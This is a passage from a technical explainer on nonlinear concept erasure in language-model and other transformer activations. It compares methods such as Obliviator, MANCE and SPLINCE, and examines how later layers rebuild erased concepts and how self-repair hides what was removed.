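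However, the control also exposes a weakness in the probe. Gender and profession are strongly correlated in these biographies, so anyone who can predict the profession can beat the majority guess on gender by choosing the more common gender in that profession. The probe failed to do this, so it missed information that was still there. The nonlinear eraser trains networks to find the concept and then edits the activations to make those networks predict it incorrectly, so it may have made gender undetectable to networks of this kind without removing it. Avitan and colleagues describe their scores as measurements with one fixed type of probe, not as a guarantee that nobody could recover the concept.

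The leakage figures are therefore minimums for how much a probe can recover, and they do not separate gender itself from correlated traits. A more direct test would train and test the network on one profession at a time, so that knowing the profession would not help it predict gender.

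## Can nonlinear erasure remove the rest, and what does it damage?

Nonlinear erasers can reduce a small neural network's accuracy at predicting the concept to chance in most of the cases researchers have tried. In the July 2026 comparison by Avitan and colleagues, the best eraser did so for 34 of 39 combinations of model and concept, while accuracy on a second concept fell by at most 5 percentage points. But nobody has proved that these edits remove the concept from a real model's activations. If the concept is correlated with information that users want to keep, any method that removes the concept completely must also damage that information.

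### Kernel erasure

One early approach applied linear erasure to a longer list of features computed from each activation. A kernel is a similarity score between two activations that equals the dot product of their feature lists, so researchers can use very long or even infinite lists without writing them out. For an activation of two numbers, a degree-2 polynomial kernel corresponds to six features: the two numbers, their squares, their product and a constant.

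*Kernelized Concept Erasure* applies RLACE's contest between a predictor and a projection to these features. The exact computation takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples, so the method approximates each activation's features with 1,024 numbers and projects one direction out of them. A language model cannot use the projected features, so a neural network learns to turn each original activation into a new one whose features match them.

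Erasure with one kernel did not protect against classifiers that used another. After erasure with a polynomial kernel on GloVe vectors, a classifier with the same kernel and settings identified gender with 59% accuracy on average. A polynomial classifier with different settings scored 98%, and a neural network with one hidden layer scored 97% regardless of the kernel used for erasure.

A one-dimensional activation x shows how this can happen. In one class, x is −1 or 1, equally often. In the other, it is 0 half of the time, and −√2 or √2 a quarter of the time each. In both classes x averages 0 and x² averages 1, so linear erasure on the features x and x² has nothing to remove. Yet (x² − 1)² is always 0 in the first class and always 1 in the second. A classifier that uses fourth powers separates the classes perfectly, and a neural network can learn to do the same.

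Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) note in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that linear erasure in a feature space protects only against classifiers that are linear in that space, unless the features are roughly Gaussian.

Kernel erasure did little damage, though that is a weak point in its favor if most of the concept remains. With a Gaussian kernel, accuracy at predicting profession from BERT's activations fell from 76.9% to 74.2%.

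### Matching the two distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, tries to make the edited activations of the two classes follow the same distribution. It measures the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within class 1 + average similarity within class 2 − 2 × average similarity between the classes.

The similarity comes from a Gaussian kernel, so it is near 1 for activations that are close together and near 0 for distant ones. If the classes are thoroughly mixed, an activation is as similar to the other class as to its own, and the terms cancel.

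The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. LEOPARD then adjusts an orthogonal projection step by step to lower the MMD. It had trouble removing strong linear signals, so Saillenfest and Lemberger also built a version that first applies a form of LEACE.

LEOPARD's edit is still a projection, so it shows what projection can achieve if it may delete as many directions as it needs. On BERT's activations for the biographies, the version with LEACE gave these results:

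| Dimensions kept | Nonlinear probe's accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (no edit) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time. LEOPARD had to delete 618 of the 768 dimensions to bring gender accuracy within 2.4 points of that, and profession accuracy fell by 14.5 points. Saillenfest and Lemberger accept that linear edits are poorly suited to concepts that a model encodes nonlinearly.

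Partial erasure may still be useful for fairness. Before erasure, a classifier recognised women's professions less reliably than men's in fields with few women, and the correlation between this gap and the share of women in a field was 0.84. Keeping 250 dimensions reduced the correlation to 0.13, and the classifier identified professions with 70.1% accuracy.

### Obliviator removes statistical dependence

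Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, transforms the activations with a neural network instead of a projection. It uses the fact that two variables are independent only if no function of one is correlated with any function of the other. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) turns this into a number. It considers smooth functions of the activation and of the label, and adds up the squared strengths of the separate ways in which they vary together. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the activation and the label are independent. From n examples, the estimate is

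HSIC ≈ trace(KHLH)/n²,

where K holds the similarities between the examples' activations, L holds the similarities between their labels, and H subtracts the averages. The functions have to be smooth because a sufficiently jagged function can match the labels in any finite sample by chance.

Each round of Obliviator has two steps:

1. Train a neural network to transform the activations so that they have low HSIC with the unwanted label. At the same time, the transformed activations should keep high HSIC with the original activations, with those from the previous round and, if labels are available, with a wanted concept such as profession.
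2. Find functions of the transformed activations that are strongly correlated with the information to keep but uncorrelated with the unwanted label. Use their values as the input to the next round.

Kernel erasure uses a fixed list of features and removes a linear signal from it. Obliviator changes the activations until no smooth function of them correlates with the label. Akbari and colleagues do this in small steps because optimising competing aims all at once would probably produce a poor compromise. They found that a suitable network could still distinguish men from women in the same profession after earlier nonlinear erasers, whereas Obliviator made the two groups overlap. Obliviator also preserved more of the wanted information when the activations came from more capable models, which separate different concepts better.

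### MANCE stays close to natural activations

Avitan and colleagues were concerned that an edit might move an activation to a place that no real text would produce, and damage other concepts on the way. Natural activations appear to fill only a small part of the space. For sycophancy, the researchers estimated that they vary in only 34 to 53 dimensions locally, although the language models' activations have at least 896 numbers. Their method, MANCE (manifold-aware concept erasure), keeps its edits close to this region, which they call the manifold. It runs for 60 rounds:

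1. Train a neural network to predict the concept from the current activations. To save time, MANCE retrains it only every eighth round.
2. For each activation, compute the gradient of the network's prediction, which is the direction in which a small change affects the prediction most.
3. Find the most similar unedited activations and the directions in which they vary most. Keep only the part of the gradient along those directions, and give more weight to directions with more variation.
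4. Move the activation along the resulting direction by at most a tenth of its average distance to those neighbours.

If u is the resulting direction, scaled to length one, the edit in each round is

x′ = x − λ(x·u)u.

With λ = 1, this is the ordinary projection formula. MANCE uses the largest λ that the distance limit allows, up to 64, and the average was about 29. Many of its steps therefore push the component past zero, which changes the network's prediction without necessarily removing the information behind it.

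MANCE can also follow another eraser. MANCE+ applies LEACE first, and MANCE++ applies LEACE and then the covariance step described in the previous section.

### Erasure under a fixed limit on damage

A comparison of erasers is fair only if they are all allowed the same amount of collateral damage. To measure this damage, Avitan and colleagues chose a second concept for each of the three they erased: profession for gender, helpfulness for safety, and which answer a person preferred for sycophancy. For each method, they considered only rounds in which accuracy on the second concept fell by no more than a set limit, and reported the one with the least leakage. A method covers a combination of model and concept if at least one of its rounds stayed within the limit.

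The comparison included IGBP, an older method that trains a neural network, moves each activation onto the network's decision boundary, and repeats. The last row shows MANCE++ without its restrictions on direction and distance.

| Method | Leakage, 1-point limit | At chance / covered | Leakage, 5-point limit | At chance / covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGBP | 9.5 | 4 / 37 | 9.4 | 4 / 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 / 39 | 4.0 | 13 / 39 |
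| MANCE | 5.3 | 13 / 35 | 1.8 | 24 / 39 |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 | 23 / 38 | 0.7 | 29 / 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 / 33 | 0.0 | 34 / 38 |
| MANCE++, unrestricted | 5.7 | 7 / 20 | 10.0 | 11 / 32 |

All of these leave much less than the 18 to 19 points that remain after LEACE. Gender was again the hardest concept. With the 5-point limit, MANCE++ brought the probe to chance on gender in 12 of 13 models, while Obliviator did so in none and left 24.6 points of leakage in Mistral-7B. Allowing slightly more damage can greatly reduce leakage. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, MANCE++ left 21.5 points on gender with a 1-point limit but only 0.8 with a 3-point limit.

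Another table in the same paper gives Obliviator an average leakage of 0.0 at every damage limit. That average covers only 13 of the 39 combinations (19 at the loosest limit), and Obliviator had already reached chance in all of them. Avitan and colleagues say it exceeded the damage limit in the others, but in their main comparison it stays within the limit in all 39. Whichever is right, the 0.0 describes only the easier combinations, so the 4.0 to 4.3 in the main comparison is a better guide.

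The count of combinations at chance slightly understates Obliviator's success, though. For the safety concept, in at least five models, the probe scored 0.7 or 0.8 points below the majority guess after Obliviator. Those scores count as failures because they fall outside the half-point margin for chance, even though the probe did no better than the majority guess.

The results also look better than they are because the researchers used the same test examples to choose the round with the least leakage and to report that leakage. MANCE has 60 rounds to choose from, so one round in which the probe happened to train badly could produce a score at chance.

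The unrestricted version of MANCE++ did much worse. With a 5-point limit, it covered 32 combinations and left 10 points of leakage, even though it used the same preparatory steps and the same kind of network. Avitan and colleagues conclude that staying on the manifold is what makes the edits precise. But the unrestricted version drops two restrictions at once. It follows the full gradient, and it uses λ = 29.31 for every activation instead of limiting how far each one moves, so an activation with a large component along the gradient could move very far. The experiment shows that the two restrictions help together, but not how much of the benefit comes from natural directions and how much from small steps.

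A score at chance also shows only that one family of probes failed to recover the concept. MANCE++ trains against one kind of neural network, and the researchers test it with smaller networks of a similar kind. Kernel erasure looked fairly successful until its developers tried a different classifier. Akbari and colleagues recovered attributes that earlier nonlinear erasers had supposedly removed, and Avitan and colleagues later recovered gender after applying Obliviator. A stronger probe may also recover concepts after MANCE++ is applied.

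### Correlated information has to suffer

Even a perfect eraser would do some damage. In the earlier dataset, 80% of the men and 20% of the women are surgeons, the rest are nurses, and there are equal numbers of men and women. Before the edit, a classifier could identify everyone's profession correctly. After perfect erasure, the activations have the same distribution for both genders, so any classifier that uses them must label the same share q of men and women as surgeons. It gets at least |0.8 − q| of the men and at least |0.2 − q| of the women wrong. These shares add up to at least 0.6, so the average error is at least 30%.

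This limit applies to every method, linear or not, but only to predicting profession from the edited activations alone. Someone who also knew each person's gender might do better.

Avitan and colleagues' experiments on photographs show the same tension. For each facial attribute they erased, they tried to preserve either the five attributes least correlated with it or the five most correlated. Being male, for example, has a correlation of about 0.8 in absolute value with wearing lipstick. With a 1-point limit on damage, MANCE++ covered 39 of 40 attributes when the attributes to be preserved were nearly unrelated to the erased one, but only 19 when they were closely related. Obliviator covered 15 in the first case and 2 in the second. Its average leakage was 0.0 in both, here clearly because it covered so few attributes.

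If only linear probes matter, SPLINCE offers a way to protect one chosen task. For a concept z and a wanted label y, its matrix P has to satisfy

P Cov(x, z) = 0 and P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y).

Holstege and colleagues proved that, among the edits that meet both conditions, SPLINCE is the only one with the smallest average squared change. If the two covariances are perpendicular after whitening, SPLINCE and LEACE are the same edit.

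In the earlier two-number example, the concept varies along (1, 0), and LEACE maps (x₁, x₂) to (0.8x₂, x₂), with an average squared change of 1.36. If the covariance with the label to be preserved points along (1, 1), SPLINCE maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂), and the change is 1.40. If that covariance points along (3, 1), which is closer to the concept direction, the result is (3x₂, x₂), and the change rises to 6.2. Preserving a label that is closely aligned with the concept can therefore distort the activations badly, which Holstege and colleagues list as a limitation.

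To test whether this protection is useful, they also trained classifiers on biographies in which being a professor was increasingly correlated with gender, then tested them on biographies with no such correlation. The stronger the correlation in training, the more SPLINCE outperformed LEACE, both in overall accuracy and for the group with the lowest accuracy. The classifiers were trained with a penalty on large weights. Without that penalty, the two edits would have led to identical predictions. SPLINCE does not specifically target nonlinear information, so the leakage described in the previous section remains a problem.

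### How much could a perfect eraser keep?

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives an upper limit. Let X be the original activation, A the concept and Z the edited activation. If Z carries no information about A, then

I(Z;X) = I(Z;X|A) ≤ H(X|A).

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the activation that remains once someone knows the concept. Suppose there are four equally common activations, two from men's biographies and two from women's. Seeing the activation gives two bits of information, one of which is gender. An eraser can map the first man's and first woman's activations to one output, and the second man's and second woman's to another. The output then gives no information about gender and keeps the other bit, which is the most the limit allows.

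If an edit keeps u bits about the original activation, and u is more than H(X|A), then at least u − H(X|A) bits about the concept remain. The analysis assumes that the number of possible activations is finite and larger than the number of concept values, and that no activation occurs with two different concept values. For some data, there may be no edit that reaches this limit.

The limit applies only to how many bits are lost. Losing even one bit from an activation with thousands of numbers can do harm, because the lost information may be what a classifier needed most, as the surgeon example shows.

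In October 2026, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* introduced a method that would reach this limit under ideal conditions. It uses an autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns an activation into a code of 512 numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from the code and the concept label. The training loss is

reconstruction error + weight × HSIC(code, concept).

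Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. The HSIC term penalises any trace that remains.

The theorem behind the method makes four assumptions:

- The concept and a hidden remainder together determine the activation, and different combinations of the two always give different activations.
- The concept and the remainder are independent.
- The decoder rebuilds every activation perfectly.
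- The code is independent of the concept in the whole population, not just in the training sample.

The last assumption implies I(X;Z) = H(X|C) − H(X|Z,C), where X is the activation, C the concept and Z the code. If X can be perfectly reconstructed from Z and C, the second term is zero, so the code keeps H(X|C) bits of information about the activation. No other code that is a fixed function of the activation and independent of the concept can keep more.

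Erasure is therefore one of the theorem's assumptions, not something it proves. The theorem shows that if its assumptions hold, the code loses as little as possible. The paper acknowledges that training on a finite sample may never meet these conditions. It also proves that when the reconstruction error is small, little of the hidden remainder is lost, provided that small changes in the activation can't correspond to large changes in the remainder.

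The independence assumption is unrealistic for biographies, where profession and gender are correlated. To test what happens when it fails, the researchers generated artificial data with a remainder of three numbers and made the concept depend on the first, weakly in some runs and strongly in others. A nonlinear probe predicted the concept no better than chance in any run. As the dependence grew, the first number became gradually harder to recover from the code because it carried information about the concept, while the other two remained almost perfectly recoverable.

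It also did better than Obliviator on the biographies. With BERT's activations, profession accuracy was about 74% when a gender probe was about 56% accurate, compared with 53.7% for always guessing "man". At a similar level of gender leakage, Obliviator's profession accuracy was 61% when trained with profession labels and 56% without them. With Llama's activations, profession accuracy was about 81%, but the gender probe was still 63% accurate. The researchers trained five times per configuration and reported the run with the best trade-off, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

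### Can the edited activations go back into the model?

An eraser that produces good probe scores on saved activations may be useless inside a running model, because the later layers need a vector of the right length with values they can process.

Linear edits such as LEACE, LEOPARD and SPLINCE meet the first requirement, since they multiply each activation by a square matrix. Obliviator's output can have a different number of dimensions from its input, so there is no general way to put it back into the model. MANCE keeps the number of dimensions the same, but it has to search the stored natural activations for neighbours of every new activation. Fitting and applying MANCE to one set of activations took about eight minutes, compared with under four seconds for LEACE. Avitan and colleagues evaluated MANCE with probes on saved activations, which doesn't show how a model would behave with the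 edited ones.

The autoencoder's code is too short to put back into the model directly, so the decoder must first rebuild a full activation from the code and a label the user chooses. The researchers tried this in the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B, always choosing the label "non-toxic". The text became unusable, and its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the unedited model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Reconstruction error was the cause, since encoding and decoding the activations without changing the label did similar harm. A code of 2,048 numbers lowered perplexity to 10.9.

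Adding only the difference between two reconstructions, one with each label, worked much better:

new activation = old activation + (reconstruction as non-toxic − reconstruction as toxic).

Perplexity was then 3.81, and the average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074. But this version keeps the old activation and shifts it, which is steering, so the theorem about the code does not apply.

Full replacement did not erase toxicity either. With the 512-number code, new probes still detected toxicity in the rebuilt activations with 77.1% accuracy, compared with 86.8% before the edit and 50% for guessing. The prompt's topic alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so an edit that preserves the topic could not have brought the probes close to chance.

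## Do later layers rebuild the concept, and does the model still use it?

Later layers can rebuild an erased concept, sometimes almost immediately. In an astronomy model, LEACE removed all linear information about a galaxy's extent from the average activation after the first layer. Halfway through the second layer, a new linear probe could recover it almost as well as before the erasure. It is harder to tell whether the model still uses the concept. The output may hardly change after the edit even if the model was using the concept, because other parts of the network can compensate.

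### How an erased concept comes back

LEACE makes the class averages equal at the layer where researchers apply it, but the next MLP can make them unequal again. Suppose two of the numbers in an activation, a and b, are each either −1 or 1, and they have the same sign in deceptive texts and opposite signs in honest texts. If each number is positive in half the texts of each class, both average zero in both classes, so LEACE has nothing to remove.

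In one common design, each neuron in an MLP computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. One neuron can compute a + b and another −a − b. Their outputs add up to |a + b|, which is 2 for deceptive texts and 0 for honest ones. Once the MLP adds this total to the residual stream, a linear probe can separate the classes perfectly. The MLP has converted information about deception that was already in its inputs into a form that linear probes can use.

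Attention can also bring the concept back from tokens that the edit missed, as in the earlier example of "Maria". It can sometimes do so even when every token is edited, as in the astronomy model.

### Recovery within one attention step

Zhang, Bietti and colleagues studied AION-1, a transformer for astronomical data, in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026). They used it to estimate redshift, the amount a galaxy's light has shifted towards longer wavelengths, which indicates its distance. The model received 585 tokens per galaxy: nine for measurements such as brightness at different wavelengths, and 576 for patches of an image.

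The researchers erased the concept of a galaxy's spatial extent, measured by how much of its light falls outside a small circle at the centre. The model clearly used this concept, because R² for redshift fell from 0.931 to 0.556 when they replaced each image with a compact blob of the same brightness. That is below the 0.869 reached by predictions from the nine measurements alone. Predictions worsened most for the most extended galaxies, where the blob was most misleading.

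Zhang and colleagues then applied LEACE to the output of the first of the model's twelve layers. On the galaxies they used to fit the edit, the largest remaining covariance between extent and any number in the average activation was 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is zero apart from rounding error. As a control, they fitted LEACE to randomly shuffled values of extent, so it removed one direction unrelated to the real values. The table shows R² for new linear probes on other galaxies.

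| Stage | Extent: no edit | Extent: LEACE | Extent: control | Redshift: no edit | Redshift: LEACE | Redshift: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of layer 1 (edit) | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.902 | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
| After attention in layer 2 | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.912 | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.823 |
| End of the encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.932 | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

A single attention step brought R² for extent from zero back to 0.909, almost the same as in the unedited model. Redshift predictions also recovered at first but fell behind again in later layers, ending about 0.05 below the unedited model, compared with 0.01 for the control. The model had evidently been using something in the erased direction that the recovered information could not fully replace.

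The recovery is consistent with the theorem behind LEACE. Zhang and colleagues fitted the edit to each galaxy's average activation over all 585 tokens, then applied it to every token. Because the edit is affine, averaging the edited tokens gives the same result as editing the average. The theorem therefore covers the average but not the individual tokens.

Suppose a galaxy had only two tokens, one for its centre and one for its edge. After the edit, one number in the activation might be s at the centre and −s at the edge, where s is the galaxy's extent. These values average to zero for every galaxy, so a probe on the average can't recover the extent. But an attention head can weight the tokens unequally. If it gives the centre 75% of the weight and the edge 25%, it computes 0.75s − 0.25s = 0.5s, and a linear probe can then read the extent from the result.

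This could explain why one attention step was enough, but Zhang and colleagues say their measurements do not show whether the model recomputed the erased representation or formed a different one.

This result covers one concept in one model, AION-1, which isn't a language model. Still, the same problem can arise in a language model if researchers label every token in a text "deceptive" or "honest" and fit one edit to all the tokens. The covariance between the edited activations and the label is then zero on average over positions, but it may be positive at some positions and negative at others. An attention head that attends more to some positions than others could recover the label.

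### Erasing the concept at every layer

Recovery complicates amnesic probing, in which Elazar and colleagues erased a property from BERT's activations and measured how much worse the model predicted words. According to *LEACE*, they had to edit one layer at a time because INLP does so much unintended damage that applying it to several layers turns the output into gibberish.

*LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech test on BERT with its own edit, again one layer at a time. Erasing part of speech made little difference to BERT's predictions until layer 8, and accuracy dropped most at layer 11, although linear probes predict part of speech best from earlier layers. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, but it had deleted 360 directions, so the damage may have had little to do with part of speech.

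The paper concludes that the effect of part of speech on BERT's output is concentrated in layer 11. But recovery could produce the same pattern, because BERT has nine layers left to rebuild the property after an edit at layer 3 and only one after an edit at layer 11. BERT may therefore use the property at an early layer even if an edit there has little effect.

Concept scrubbing addresses this by applying LEACE at every layer. *LEACE* tested it on seven models from Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia families. The researchers labelled parts of speech with an automatic tagger, fitted the edits on about four million tokens and tested the models on another four million. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions at every layer, choosing new ones for each batch of text.

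The results are in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. Bits per byte is the base-2 logarithm of per-byte perplexity, so 0.69 bits corresponds to a perplexity of 1.6, and 1.73 bits to 3.3. The last column shows the score for predicting each token from its overall frequency, without using the context.

| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
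| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The paper takes this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. Heavy reliance is expected, but the table probably overstates its extent. SAL deletes the same directions as LEACE but raises the loss by another 0.6 to 1.5 bits. The paper attributes the difference to collateral damage and says that using SAL alone would have led to an overestimate of the effect of part of speech.

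LEACE may cause such damage too. In three of the Pythia models, predictions after LEACE were worse than predictions based on token frequency alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use context, or at least token frequency, so the edits must have disrupted something else as well.

The random control is also weaker than it looks. Each LLaMA 7B activation has 4,096 numbers, so deleting fewer than 20 random directions removes less than 0.5% of the variance on average. The directions that encode part of speech probably account for much more. A stricter control would delete unrelated directions that account for as much variance.

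A model may still be able to use the concept even after every layer is scrubbed, because each layer may receive nonlinear traces of it and can process them nonlinearly before the next edit. *LEACE* calls for testing concepts narrower than part of speech and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

### Other components can hide the loss

Sometimes a model's output barely changes after researchers remove a part it was using, because later parts of the network compensate for the missing one. Researchers call this self-repair.

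*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) describes a well-studied case in GPT-2 small. The prompt is "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". Three attention heads help write this name. In the intact model, the correct name scores 2.57 higher than the competing one. Removing the three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

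To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measured each head's effect in the intact model and again after removing the three main heads. They ranked the heads by how much their effect had grown. This ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage did not reveal the backups.

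They also removed the main heads while holding the heads they had identified at their original outputs, so that these could not respond to the removal. The margin then fell sharply, which is good evidence that the response of these heads had been keeping the answer correct.

These experiments remove whole heads, whereas a projection removes one direction from the sum of earlier components' outputs. But later heads and MLPs take that sum as input, so they can respond to a projection in the same way. Even if the output stays the same after an edit, the model may have been using the concept before it.

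### Did the backups switch on, or were they already pushing back?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like self-repair comes from the way researchers remove components. They asked four chat models whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They varied these neurons' signals step by step rather than simply deleting them.

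Suppose a neuron outputs 4 for a true statement and 2 for a matching false one. Ahmad and colleagues measure any change to it as a dose:

dose = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Here m is the midpoint of the two values, v is the value the researcher sets, and Δ is the value for the opposite statement minus the value for the actual one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite statement.

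Setting the neuron to zero distorts its signal instead of removing it, because the neuron normally outputs 2 to 4 and zero is outside that range. For the true statement, the dose is 2(3 − 0)/(−2) = −3, which signals "false" far more strongly than the matching false statement does. For the false statement, the dose is 2(3 − 0)/2 = 3, which exaggerates a signal that was already correct.

Setting the neuron to its average over the dataset gives a dose of zero on average if true and false statements are equally common. The dose for an individual pair can still be far from zero, and Ahmad and colleagues measured doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. Another common method replaces the neuron's value with one from a randomly chosen example. In a balanced set of similar statements, that gives a dose near 1 or −1, depending on the example. Projection has the same problem because it also sets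 a component to zero or to the average, whatever the input.

The researchers then measured how much components in later layers contributed to the correct verdict at each dose. For most of them, the relationship was close to a straight line:

contribution = constant + slope × dose.

In the unedited model, where the dose is 1, a component with a constant of 0.5 and a slope of −1.5 contributes −1, which counts against the correct answer. At a dose of 0, it contributes 0.5. The component responds to the neuron in the same way at every dose, and removing the neuron's signal only removes the −1.5 that the signal caused. A researcher who sees only these two results might wrongly conclude that the component became active as a backup.

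Of the 81 later components the researchers tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 of these opposed the neuron's signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at doses of 0.5 and −0.5 with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. A backup that switched on only after the signal was lost would have stayed flat and then risen. In the GPT-2 circuit for names, seven of the ten testable heads followed the straight-line rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

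Normalisation could also cause apparent repair. Models rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer uses it, so removing a large component makes the remaining components larger. Ahmad and colleagues found that this explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked.

Their evidence is persuasive for the components they tested, but they chose components whose weights were linked to words about truth or falsity, and nearly all their results come from one task. They acknowledge that other components may be inactive until something is removed. Their account conflicts with Gong and colleagues' description of the backups as dormant, but it is compatible with the experiment that held the heads at their original outputs. Whether the heads switched on or stopped pushing back, their change kept the answer correct, so the model's reliance on the missing part looked smaller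 in the output than it was.

Setting a component to zero doesn't always exaggerate its importance. In the astronomy model, Zhang and colleagues found that zeroing one attention head lowered R² for redshift by 0.052, while replacing its output with the average lowered it by 0.099.

### Layers also correct each other in unedited models

Later layers often cancel part of what earlier ones write, even when nobody has edited the model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In every family except GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, consecutive layers tended to add vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both vectors have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Layers further apart did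 not show this pattern.

The models learn this during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it after 5% of training, but it had appeared by 21%.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds directly to the one before it by scaling the earlier layer's contribution up and down. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer instead restored some of the missing content by writing a vector that partly pointed in the missing direction, especially in the early layers.

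The cancellation is also selective. When an activation changes by a small amount d along certain directions, the next layer adds roughly λd, making the total change (1 + λ)d. The next layer cancels the change completely if λ is −1 and strengthens it if λ is positive. Patrawala and colleagues examined the fifty directions along which a layer's contribution was largest, in cases where the next layer opposed that contribution. Together, these directions accounted for at least 15% of the contribution's variance. Many had λ close to −1, while another group had λ around 0.5.

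A projection also changes the activation by subtracting a component. Along a direction where λ is close to −1, the next layer would add back about as much as the projection removed. This inference relies on an approximation that holds only for small changes, and Patrawala and colleagues did not test it on concept erasure. But it suggests that some directions are poor targets for a one-layer edit, even if a probe reads them perfectly.

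### Readable information may not be what the model uses

Probes can point to the wrong component, as they did in the astronomy model. In its first layer, one attention head encoded spatial extent better than any other, with an R² of 0.767. Yet when Zhang and colleagues set that head's output to zero, R² for redshift changed by less than 0.002, however extended the galaxies were. The model was using extent, but the other eleven heads encoded it too. A probe on those eleven together reached an R² of 0.771, about the same as the best head alone.

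Probes would have missed the head that mattered most. It ranked last of the twelve for spatial extent and encoded the amount of dust in a galaxy only weakly, with an R² of 0.264. But zeroing it lowered R² for redshift by 0.052, while zeroing any other head in that layer lowered it by at most 0.003. The effect was largest for the dustiest galaxies. Zhang and colleagues tested several explanations of what this head computes, and none fitted.

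Some behaviours do depend on something much simpler, and a model's refusals, for example, can depend heavily on a single direction.

In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured a model's use of a concept more directly, from the probabilities the model assigns to the next word. They used LEACE to find a direction for a concept, such as whether a verb is singular or plural, and split each last-layer activation into a concept part, which lies along this direction, and the rest.

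Testing whether the remaining activations still predict the concept can be misleading. Suppose a model uses only two verb forms, "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30% of the time. Knowing which verb it is then tells you whether the verb is singular or plural, which is 0.88 bits of information about number. An edit could remove all of that information only by also removing the verb's identity.

To break this link, Guerner and colleagues combined the rest of one activation with the concept parts of others chosen at random, and averaged the model's word probabilities over these combinations. If the rest no longer affects whether the model prefers singular or plural verbs, then the concept is gone from the rest, as far as the output is concerned. They did the same in reverse for the concept part and calculated four scores, each of which should ideally be 1:

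- **Erasure** is the share of information about the concept that the rest no longer provides.
- **Encapsulation** is the share that the concept part provides by itself.
- **Containment** is high if the concept part gives little other information about the next word.
- **Stability** is the share of other information about the next word that the rest keeps.

| Concept and model | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
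|---|---|---|---|---|
| English verb number, GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| English verb number, Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| French grammatical gender, a French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

For these concepts, the edit preserved nearly all the other information about the next word but did not remove the concept completely. Over all the concepts Guerner and colleagues tested, including opinions in restaurant reviews, erasure averaged 0.64 and encapsulation 0.50. About a third of the information about the concept still reached the output, and no later layer could have rebuilt it, because the edit was in the last layer. They could not tell whether the model encoded the remainder nonlinearly or LEACE had found a slightly wrong direction because of correlated features.

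Replacing the concept part controlled whether both English models produced singular or plural verbs, but it did not control gender in French.

### Different directions can produce the same behaviour

Researchers often test what a direction represents by steering with it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a direction doesn't necessarily represent formality just because steering with it makes text more formal, since many other directions could have the same effect.

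For a small steering vector v, the change in the model's output scores is approximately Jv, where the matrix J records how sensitive each score is to each number in the activation. Suppose there is a direction v₀ that has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv.

Steering with v plus any multiple of v₀ therefore has the same effect as steering with v alone, so we can't tell from the effect on the output which of these vectors the model uses.

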